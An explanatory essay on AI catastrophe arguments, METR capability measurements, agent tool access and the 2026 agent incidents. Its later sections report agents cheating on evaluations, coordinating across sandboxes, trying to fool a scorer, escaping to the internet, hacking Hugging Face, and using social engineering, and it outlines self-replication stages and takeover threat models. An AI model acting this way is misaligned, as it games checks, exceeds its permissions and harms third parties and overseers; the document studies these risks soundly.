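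The book also compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a bigger reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see which rung that is. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest such a ladder. This objection is weak because every rung below the top would feel safe whether or not the top one explodes. Its better objection is that the book describes accidents with reactors and spacecraft but leaves out the reactors that ran safely and the spacecraft that came home. Yudkowsky's own example of Viking 1 has the same fault. It was the first American craft to land on Mars, it landed safely on the first try, and NASA had planned for it to work there for only 90 days.

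### Learning before the critical try

In a 2022 list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky, Christiano accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he said Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects them to learn a great deal. For example, they can build small models of alignment failures and work towards standards nobody can yet meet for understanding a network's internal workings.

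Christiano is more worried that nothing forces developers to do this work. An aircraft with a bad wing won't fly, so its makers have to fix the wing, but a developer can build and sell a very capable AI system without solving alignment. Christiano therefore thinks the lack of retries makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

In the comments on *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied people could learn something, and that the dispute is about whether they can learn *enough*. One of them imagines Alice asking whether her paintings will sell well enough to cover the rent. Bob tells her she underestimates how much sales help with rent, which doesn't answer her question. But Yudkowsky hasn't answered whether people can learn enough, either. His stories show that careful engineers can fall short, but they don't show how far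 lessons from weak AI systems carry over to strong ones.

The alignment researcher Sam Marks, also writing there, breaks the question into stages. At each level of ability there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and work on the previous level can reduce it. If *p*ᵢ is the chance at level *i*, given survival up to that point, then the total risk over *n* levels is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

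With five levels and an invented risk of 10% at each, the total risk is about 41%. If earlier work halves the risk at each level, the total falls to about 23%. Preparation would then be well worth doing, but the remaining risk would still be terrible. Yudkowsky in effect expects one of the *p*ᵢ to be close to 1 whatever anyone learns beforehand. Marks had earlier given a reason to doubt this by suggesting that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are any good at it. Developers would then have some chances to catch them and practise.

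Gradual progress provides more levels to practise on, but it also sets a deadline. Another comment uses an asteroid heading for Earth to distinguish a time limit from a critical try. If people can send up rockets to deflect it, they face a time limit, but they may have time to watch the first one miss and send a second. If their only defence is a shield close to Earth, they face a critical try, because they can't learn whether the shield works until the asteroid arrives, however early they build it.

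Trial and error might fail for AI if developers have too few chances to correct their mistakes before a dangerous system arrives. If that system were three years away and each round of correction took six months, developers would get six rounds, each on a more capable system than the last, and their safety methods would need to be good enough by the sixth. The actual number of rounds depends on how fast AI progresses.

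### Who could take over, and how

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the phrase "first critical try" in 2024 and concluded that it proves less than people think. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the water might be poisoned and the drinker could not learn from the mistake, but people drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. Humans also landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising each part of the mission where mistakes would do less harm. A commenter on Yudkowsky's Maginot Line example remarks that both sides in a war get only one try, and one of them often wins.

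Showing that failure is *likely* therefore takes a further argument, that practice with weaker systems will not prepare people for more powerful ones. Carlsmith sees this as the central worry. It is particularly serious if the systems work against attempts to learn about their motives. *The Problem*, a summary of the case against building superintelligence, says that extinction is the expected outcome of building it with anything like present methods. The phrase "first critical try" can't support that claim by itself. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book said they had not settled three questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

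Carlsmith argues that a try becomes critical when AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. From then on, human survival depends on what AI systems choose to do. He distinguishes four ways AI systems could have this advantage.

| Kind of advantage | Who could take over | How hard it is to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent without help from others | Possible if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
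| Coordination | Several agents that agree to act together | Harder, because people may need some agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents that seek power separately at about the same time | Harder still, because it can happen even if they can't communicate |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents that seek power separately over a longer period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to stop each one |

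Suppose a bank needs a superhuman AI system to keep out a superhuman AI hacker, and an army needs AI weapons to match its enemy's. No single system could overpower humanity, because the others would stop it, but together they would hold most of the power and might be able to take over. Cutting off secret communication between them could prevent a conspiracy, but a war or natural disaster could still give them all the same opportunity at once.

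Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI system can ever take over, which would prevent the most familiar kind of critical try. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to keep capable systems from gaining power, and it supports their view that people have some choice about whether they face such a moment. The other three kinds of advantage Carlsmith describes limit that choice, because an institution can restrict each agent sensibly and still depend on all of them together. He also warns that people may not know when a critical try is happening.

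### The doomed climber

So far, safety work has at worst been too little or too late. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) present an argument that it could make matters worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher before she falls, so it is kinder to refuse.

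The argument about AI has four premises:

1. An AI safety failure will occur. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is at its first failure, the worse the result will be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers treat this as a puzzle, because the reasoning seems sound but hardly anyone will accept the conclusion. They exempt ordinary precautions, such as sterilising surgical instruments, because these don't make the instruments more dangerous.

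A calculation with invented numbers shows how the argument works and where it stops working. Suppose AI's power to do damage starts at 1 and grows by 20% a year for ten years, the chance of a failure is *p* each year, and everything ends with the first one. The expected damage is

$$E=\sum_{n=1}^{10} p\,(1-p)^{n-1}\,1.2^{\,n-1}$$

| Yearly chance of failure | Expected damage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.24 |
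| 25% | 1.63 |
| 10% | 1.45 |
| 5% | 0.97 |

Halving the chance of failure from 50% to 25% makes things worse, as the argument predicts. But reducing it below about 7% makes things better than they were at 50%, because there is then a good chance of no failure in the ten years. If growth never stops, failure becomes certain in the long run, and only near-perfect safety helps.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and machines, a problem they call bottlenecking. They add that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as the centre of a dartboard is far harder to hit than the board, while causing damage takes no precision. They don't think AI's help would solve this. If AI's powers to protect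 and to harm grow together, the balance between them will fluctuate, and one bad moment late in the process could be disastrous.

Others would rely on **mitigation**, meaning measures that limit the damage when something goes wrong. Cappelen and colleagues reply that undoing damage is usually harder than preventing it and that no measure can bring back the dead. They concede that some measures might be worth having if they work like handles fixed to a rock face, which could both help a climber up and slow her fall.

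The **holist** objects to judging everything by the first failure. In their example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and somebody can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack bigger, but it is still right to save it. Likewise, in the calculation above, halving the yearly chance of failure would halve the expected total damage if AI development continued after each failure. The paradox arises only if the first failure is also the last, either because it kills everyone or because people then give up building AI.

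Some holists add that people learn from failures, as the makers of the Comet did. The philosophers reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse. This is their weakest reply, because it assumes that people don't change how they climb after a fall.

The argument identifies a real drawback of safety work that removes small faults and makes a system easier to sell but leaves the causes of large faults in place. The philosophers note that AI that seems safe attracts money, which pays for more powerful AI. If Wentworth is right about RLHF, it may attract money in the same way. It would also remove the small, survivable failures that Shah and OpenAI expected people to learn from. The argument doesn't show that developers should abandon safety work.

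### AI that builds its successors

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, applies some of these worries to recursive self-improvement, the process that Good described. He concludes that nobody can yet call it safe, because people don't even understand its risks. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train a new language model from scratch, and it did so without any help. The new model was small and not very good, which he attributes largely to limited computing power. The test shows that AI can carry out many of the steps by itself, but he doesn't claim it shows that AI can design a system better than itself.

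The previous month, Conitzer had attended an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, where his working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to start such a process. The suggestions ranged from fixing software weaknesses to ensuring that the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes if the process took off. One is a much stronger version of today's AI that stays mostly inside computers. Another is AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in ways people can follow. The third is AI that understands the world so differently from people that they can't give it useful feedback, much as a dog can't advise its owner on whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

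That last outcome would break the condition that engineers understand the cause of a failure, and they might not even recognise the failure. Conitzer notes that Anthropic expects something much milder, because even a very clever AI can't find out in a weekend what a drug does over decades. He doesn't say how likely each outcome is, and doubts anyone has thought about it carefully enough to say.

Some developers hope AI will also do the alignment research. Conitzer welcomes its help but thinks *fully* automating the work is a contradiction in terms, because building the system that takes over would itself be alignment research, the last that people did. Handing over the work of correction would then itself be a critical try. OpenAI's plan for its staff and AI to do this research together avoids the problem only while people can still judge what the AI proposes.

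Conitzer also asks why a developer would start the process if it is so dangerous. He models two developers who each decide whether to start. Starting gives a developer a benefit of 1 and does expected damage *r* to both. The result depends on *r* and on whether the danger increases when both start.

| Expected damage *r* | A second launch doubles the damage | A second launch adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
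| Below 1/2 | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Both start, though both would be better off if neither did | Both start and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither starts | Each does what it expects the other to do |

The middle case on the left is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which people often use to describe the AI race. Conitzer thinks the bottom case on the right is closer to the excuse developers sometimes give, that a rival will do it anyway. He compares it to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights a candle, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. But neither would light one if the other didn't, so an agreement would stop both if each could trust the other to keep it.

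He suggests that the neighbours could have got into this position gradually. They lit tiny candles for years and the house never burned down, so each expects the other to carry on. Then one day the shop sells only very large candles. The neighbours have learned very little from the tiny ones about what a large one will do.

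## How fast abilities and tool access arrive

How many rounds of correction developers get depends on how quickly AI systems become able to do dangerous things and how quickly people connect them to tools. These two changes have happened at different speeds. In 2023, agents already had browsers and code runners but could do little with them. By late 2026, models could complete long tasks, and some OpenAI researchers were running sixteen or more agents at once.

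### METR's measurements

METR's time horizons are the most widely used evidence on ability. The version METR (2026) introduced in January uses 228 tasks with results a program can check, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR averages the times of the people who succeed at a task, gives each agent six attempts at it, and has reviewers look for cheating before it calculates the horizon.

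A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can have very different success rates on different two-hour tasks. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
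| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | too uncertain to use |

The first five rows use METR's January figures. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made recent horizons up to a fifth too long. This error is small compared with the intervals.

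### Three doubling times

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth seemed to have sped up, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the newer doubling time at possibly four months. The January 2026 revision gave doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later that year, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each estimated a doubling time of about four months.

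A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year. One doubling every four months grows eightfold, and one doubling every 89 days grows about seventeenfold.

The 89-day figure is the least certain. METR's previous set of tasks gave 109 days for the same period, so part of the faster growth comes from the change of tasks. GPT-4's measured horizon is at least a third shorter on the new tasks and GPT-5's is more than half again as long, which makes the measured growth between them faster.

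The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. He found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one, though difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range during 2024, so a trend that starts in that year begins with some doublings that required relatively little improvement.

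Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 both came after that period. Between them the horizon doubled about 2.4 times in nine months, or once every 3.7 months. A comparison of two models with wide intervals isn't conclusive, but the result is close to the other estimates of four months, which seems the best guess for 2025 and early 2026.

Researchers know how fast time horizons are doubling better than they know how long the horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and included people who had tried a task and failed. Every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as such people differ from one another, every horizon could be too long or too short by a factor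 of 2.3.

### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need tasks that the model fails. METR had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. It had timed people on five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could put a rough lower limit on the model's ability but not an upper one.

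Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical accident. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour result literally either, but it still changed her mind. In January she had guessed that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by early March she thought this was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

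Cheating made the next measurement less reliable. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness. In one task, the model found hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted such runs as failures. A time horizon is supposed to measure only ability, but this one also depended on the model's tendency to exceed its instructions.

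METR brought in much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on public models' abilities at tasks relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays *MIT Technology Review*'s account of the update. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

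In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's measure is worth very little because METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people on artificial tasks that seldom punish mistakes and never involve dealing with other agents. METR accepts much of this. It says its times resemble those of a new employee who doesn't know the project, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

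These faults make it unsafe to read "12 hours" as "a day and a half of a professional's work". They weaken the evidence for the trend less, because METR's tasks were about as artificial for GPT-4 as for Opus 4.6, and METR found similar exponential growth in other areas, though with longer or shorter time horizons.

### Puzzles and self-copying

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns to act in an unfamiliar puzzle environment. People can solve all the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July. On 3 September, less than six months after the release, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness.

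This is hard to reconcile with the idea that abilities will rise slowly enough for everyone to see them coming. But it doesn't show that Astra could act competently anywhere. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the foundation stressed that its puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the outside world. LeCun could fairly add that the puzzles contain no physical objects.

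AISI has tested self-replication, an ability more directly connected to loss of control. An agent that could copy itself to outside computers might keep running after its developer had shut down the original, so people might no longer be able to correct the failure. AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, divides self-replication into stages: getting money and computing power, stealing the model's own weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), installing a copy, and keeping it running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could rent cloud computers and get past simple security to copy weights, but it had trouble with identity checks and with setting up a copy that would last.

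That December, AISI reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, but warned that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. The tests were simplified and covered each stage separately. Outside the tests, an agent would have to complete every stage in order while companies tried to stop it. If there were four stages and the agent had a 60% chance at each, an invented figure, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. However, the models AISI tested are now well over a year old, and a 90% chance at each stage would raise the total to about 66%.

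### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same day. The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in context as it works. Live Science notes that many researchers objected to the higher score because competitors cannot use that software.

The 62.7% figure is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher one may matter more for safety, because customers and attackers will use whatever harness works best. A developer that tests a model in a plain harness can badly underestimate its abilities. Someone may also write a better harness months after the release, making the system more capable without anyone training a new model or starting a new safety review.

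### From plugins to fleets

Developers have usually introduced tools with tight restrictions and then loosened them. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT use outside services. Its browser plugin could read web pages but not fill in forms, and its code runner had no internet connection. A week later a game developer, Toran Bruce Richards, published AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop, had it choose the next steps and gave it access to the web and to files. Users had to approve each action unless they switched to continuous mode. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, and AutoGPT became known mostly for getting stuck repeating the same steps.

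In October 2024 Anthropic gave Claude "computer use", which let the model receive screenshots and reply with mouse movements and keystrokes, so it could in principle operate any program a person could. It completed about 15% of the tasks in a standard test of everyday computer work, compared with more than 70% for people. The next month Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to tools. Connecting ten AI applications to fifty tools can take 500 separate connectors without such a standard, but only about 60 with one, because each application and each tool then needs only one.

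Coding agents became ordinary products in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February. It worked on a programmer's machine and normally asked permission before running a command, but it had a setting to skip these requests, and Anthropic labelled that setting dangerous. In May, OpenAI released its Codex agent, which had no internet access while it worked. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI let users turn that access on.

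By 2026 the heaviest users of AI agents were running many at once. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that in mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least sixteen. Agents worked a total of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from 0.5. If each of sixteen agents took an action every thirty seconds, a person approving every action would have to make a decision about every two seconds.

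Tool access has not grown with a regular doubling time. A developer or user can make a large change to an agent's access in a day. In 2023, granting broad access was fairly harmless because models were weak. Permissions that were safe for AutoGPT because it could not use them well would not be safe for a more capable model, even if the user never decided to grant anything more.

### How many rounds of repair?

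The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose an agent starts with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and people want their safety methods to be good enough before the horizon reaches 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. If the horizon doubles every *d* months and one round of finding, correcting and checking a fault takes *c* months, the number of rounds is

$$n=\frac{d}{c}\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{167}{16}\right)\approx 3.4\,\frac{d}{c}$$

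With a repair cycle of two months, the three rates give these results:

| Doubling time | Months until 167 hours | Rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 10 | about 5 |
| 4 months | about 13.5 | about 7 |
| 7 months | about 24 | about 12 |

The two-month figure is invented. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT within days, while the makers of the Comet needed more than four years. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March 2026, so at the fastest rate the ten months would end in January 2027.

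Uncertainty about the starting point matters even more than the dispute about the rate. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling every four months, the low end leaves ten rounds and the high end fewer than three.

Most importantly, the calculation leaves out danger, and a long horizon is not dangerous in itself. An agent that could do the equivalent of a month's work on accounting software might never hurt anyone, while one with a ten-minute horizon could do damage today if it had the password to a bank account. Nothing special happens at 167 hours, either. The calculation also treats all rounds as equally useful, although a correction may fail on the next model, and it leaves out better harnesses and looser permissions. Still, it shows that developers can't assume they have the decades that aircraft engineers had, unless the growth slows a great deal or the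 measure means much less than it seems to.

### The gap between half the time and most of the time

The best evidence that a long time horizon means less than it seems to is how much the horizon shrinks when higher reliability is required. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's result that GPT-5, measured on the older tasks, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. Mythos Preview's horizon falls from at least 16 hours at 50% to 4 hours at 80%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, but it expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar.

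Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the tasks AI can reliably complete inside AI companies are much shorter than METR's chart suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used the companies' own records of real research tasks and found 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his allowance for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict, so the gap is widening.

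Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. Naam notes that an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, so the same task counts as much shorter inside the company. Measured in doublings, a factor of ten accounts for about two thirds of OpenAI's gap, leaving a factor of 3.3, or less than two doublings. This difference in speed doesn't explain the slow growth, which is Naam's more important finding.

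OpenAI published other figures that look like fast growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its November update, says that between March and October its agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Both descriptions can be true. If the success curve has the simple form given earlier, and the two groups of tasks are typically 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the figures imply roughly the following:

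| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This calculation is rough because it uses only two points in each month and extrapolates the curve well below two hours, where the data begin. OpenAI's researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Even so, the result for October agrees with Naam's figure of sixteen minutes. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate, while the 80% horizon hardly moved, so agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

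For most employers the 80% horizon is more useful, so Naam's argument is strong evidence against rapid automation of ordinary work. It is less reassuring about safety, because someone running many AI agents can try the same task several times and keep the attempt that worked. If attempts were independent, five with a 35% chance of success each would produce at least one success 88% of the time. They aren't fully independent, since METR found that agents fail some tasks every time. Repetition also helps only when success can be recognised, and it is easier to tell whether a computer break-in worked than whether research is good.

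### AI that speeds up AI research

Extrapolating from any of these doubling times assumes that the future will resemble the past, but AI might now be shortening them. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic invited METR to investigate, and four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the company. METR published its report on 5 November. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

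METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of it. If that estimate is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it would help competitors. METR noted that the baseline, the years before October 2025, may have been unusually slow, and that the index may overstate real improvement because its tasks are easy to check. Still, METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

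Anthropic's staff thought AI had made them about twelve times as productive. METR gave these informal polls little weight, and they would not imply twelvefold progress even if they were right. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Making 55% of the work twelve times as fast doubles the overall speed. If AI did that 55% instantly, the whole would still go only 2.2 times as fast, because people would have to wait for everything else, such as training runs. A feedback loop in which AI builds better AI ever faster therefore requires *f*, the share of the work that AI speeds up, to keep growing.

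Anthropic's index of research automation suggests that *f* is growing. In September the company said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people supervised the work Claude led. METR heard that AI was still contributing mainly as an assistant, but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

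OpenAI's evidence suggests a slower self-improvement loop. On its own version of the index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, estimates 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about a sixth higher, well short of double. OpenAI's researchers said that most of the central ideas behind its GPT-6 models came from people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

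The two companies may differ. Naam says Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out computing power for training as the cause, but that is only one of the inputs. The blogger Mowshowitz replies in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if you include the models Anthropic hasn't released, and that this is why earlier estimates from public models were lower. If so, outsiders who follow public releases would see the change late.

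Gradual refinement depends on whether AI speeds up corrections as much as it speeds up abilities. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez worries that each faster cycle leaves less time to check a model before it helps build the next one. In the repair calculation, developers would have half as many rounds of repair if only the doubling time were halved, but the same number if the repair cycle were halved too.

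Early evidence is mixed on how well AI agents can do safety work. OpenAI's agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, which is useful for catching misbehaviour, but only 29% of the time at building environments for training and testing models. METR found no use for the tests that AI designed. Developers can also assign more people to safety work, and OpenAI's recorded staff time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. Over the same eight months, the length of tasks that AI can complete would have quadrupled if it doubled every four months.

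## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about autonomy

METR's time horizons describe single agents working on tasks that testers gave them. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. The fullest accounts, both published on 26 August, are OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for METR and Redwood Research.

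The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand records of agents' work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Outsiders mostly have only OpenAI's account of events outside that week. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators said they had marked every important removal. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigation wanted a neutral party to have the access and independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in air crashes.

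### The test and the attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit weaknesses in software. An agent has to break into a target program through a particular flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in its own sandbox. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

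Some of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI hadn't intended. On 8 July an agent with one of these tasks left a message in a shared service that supplied the sandboxes with software, and agents in other sandboxes found the message. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging notes. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

They soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the intended flaw. But they assumed in their written reasoning that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for this. They were wrong about the scorer, so they probably already had what they needed to pass. One agent began organising a search for ways to fool the scorer and handed out hundreds of assignments. Other agents recruited those whose working time was nearly over to carry out experiments that would probably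 ruin the recruits' own runs.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. The agents were looking there for records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, and by the next morning it had found a way to make the company's servers disclose private data. Hundreds of agents dropped their other projects and joined in. They copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's live system.

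Wijk and colleagues concluded that learning how to fool the scorer was a stronger motive for the agents than getting the answers to the test. Early commentators had thought the agents wanted the answers. In WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University compared them to a student who breaks into the teacher's house for the answer key.

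OpenAI did not stop the attack. By the morning of 12 July, many of the runs had ended, including those of every coordinator the investigators identified, and the agents had learned too little about the scorer to make continuing worthwhile.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's report traces the behaviour to May. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to break into the shared software service to get them. Four days later another agent, which needed a missing protein file, left a note on the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents started finding such notes and adding their own.

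| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet, partly with the help of shared notes | A team saw forbidden internet access and message-board activity, but the service stayed in use |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it |
| 4 July | Overloaded the shared service, which they had taken over | Took it offline the next day, closed the holes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
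| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Received an alert and began an investigation |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack "end to end", as Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports, but it didn't know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

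On 20 July, while investigating its own alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. This means OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face only because they had gone on to attack OpenAI itself.

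### Other incidents

Anthropic reviewed its own past tests after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July it announced that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package written by one model had run on 15 systems.

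The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in its own cyber testing, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). In one case, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a Claude agent used social engineering, manipulating people rather than software. The 8% rate is one of the few figures that show how often such behaviour occurs as well as how bad it can get, but it comes from hacking tests, so it can't be applied to agents that book flights.

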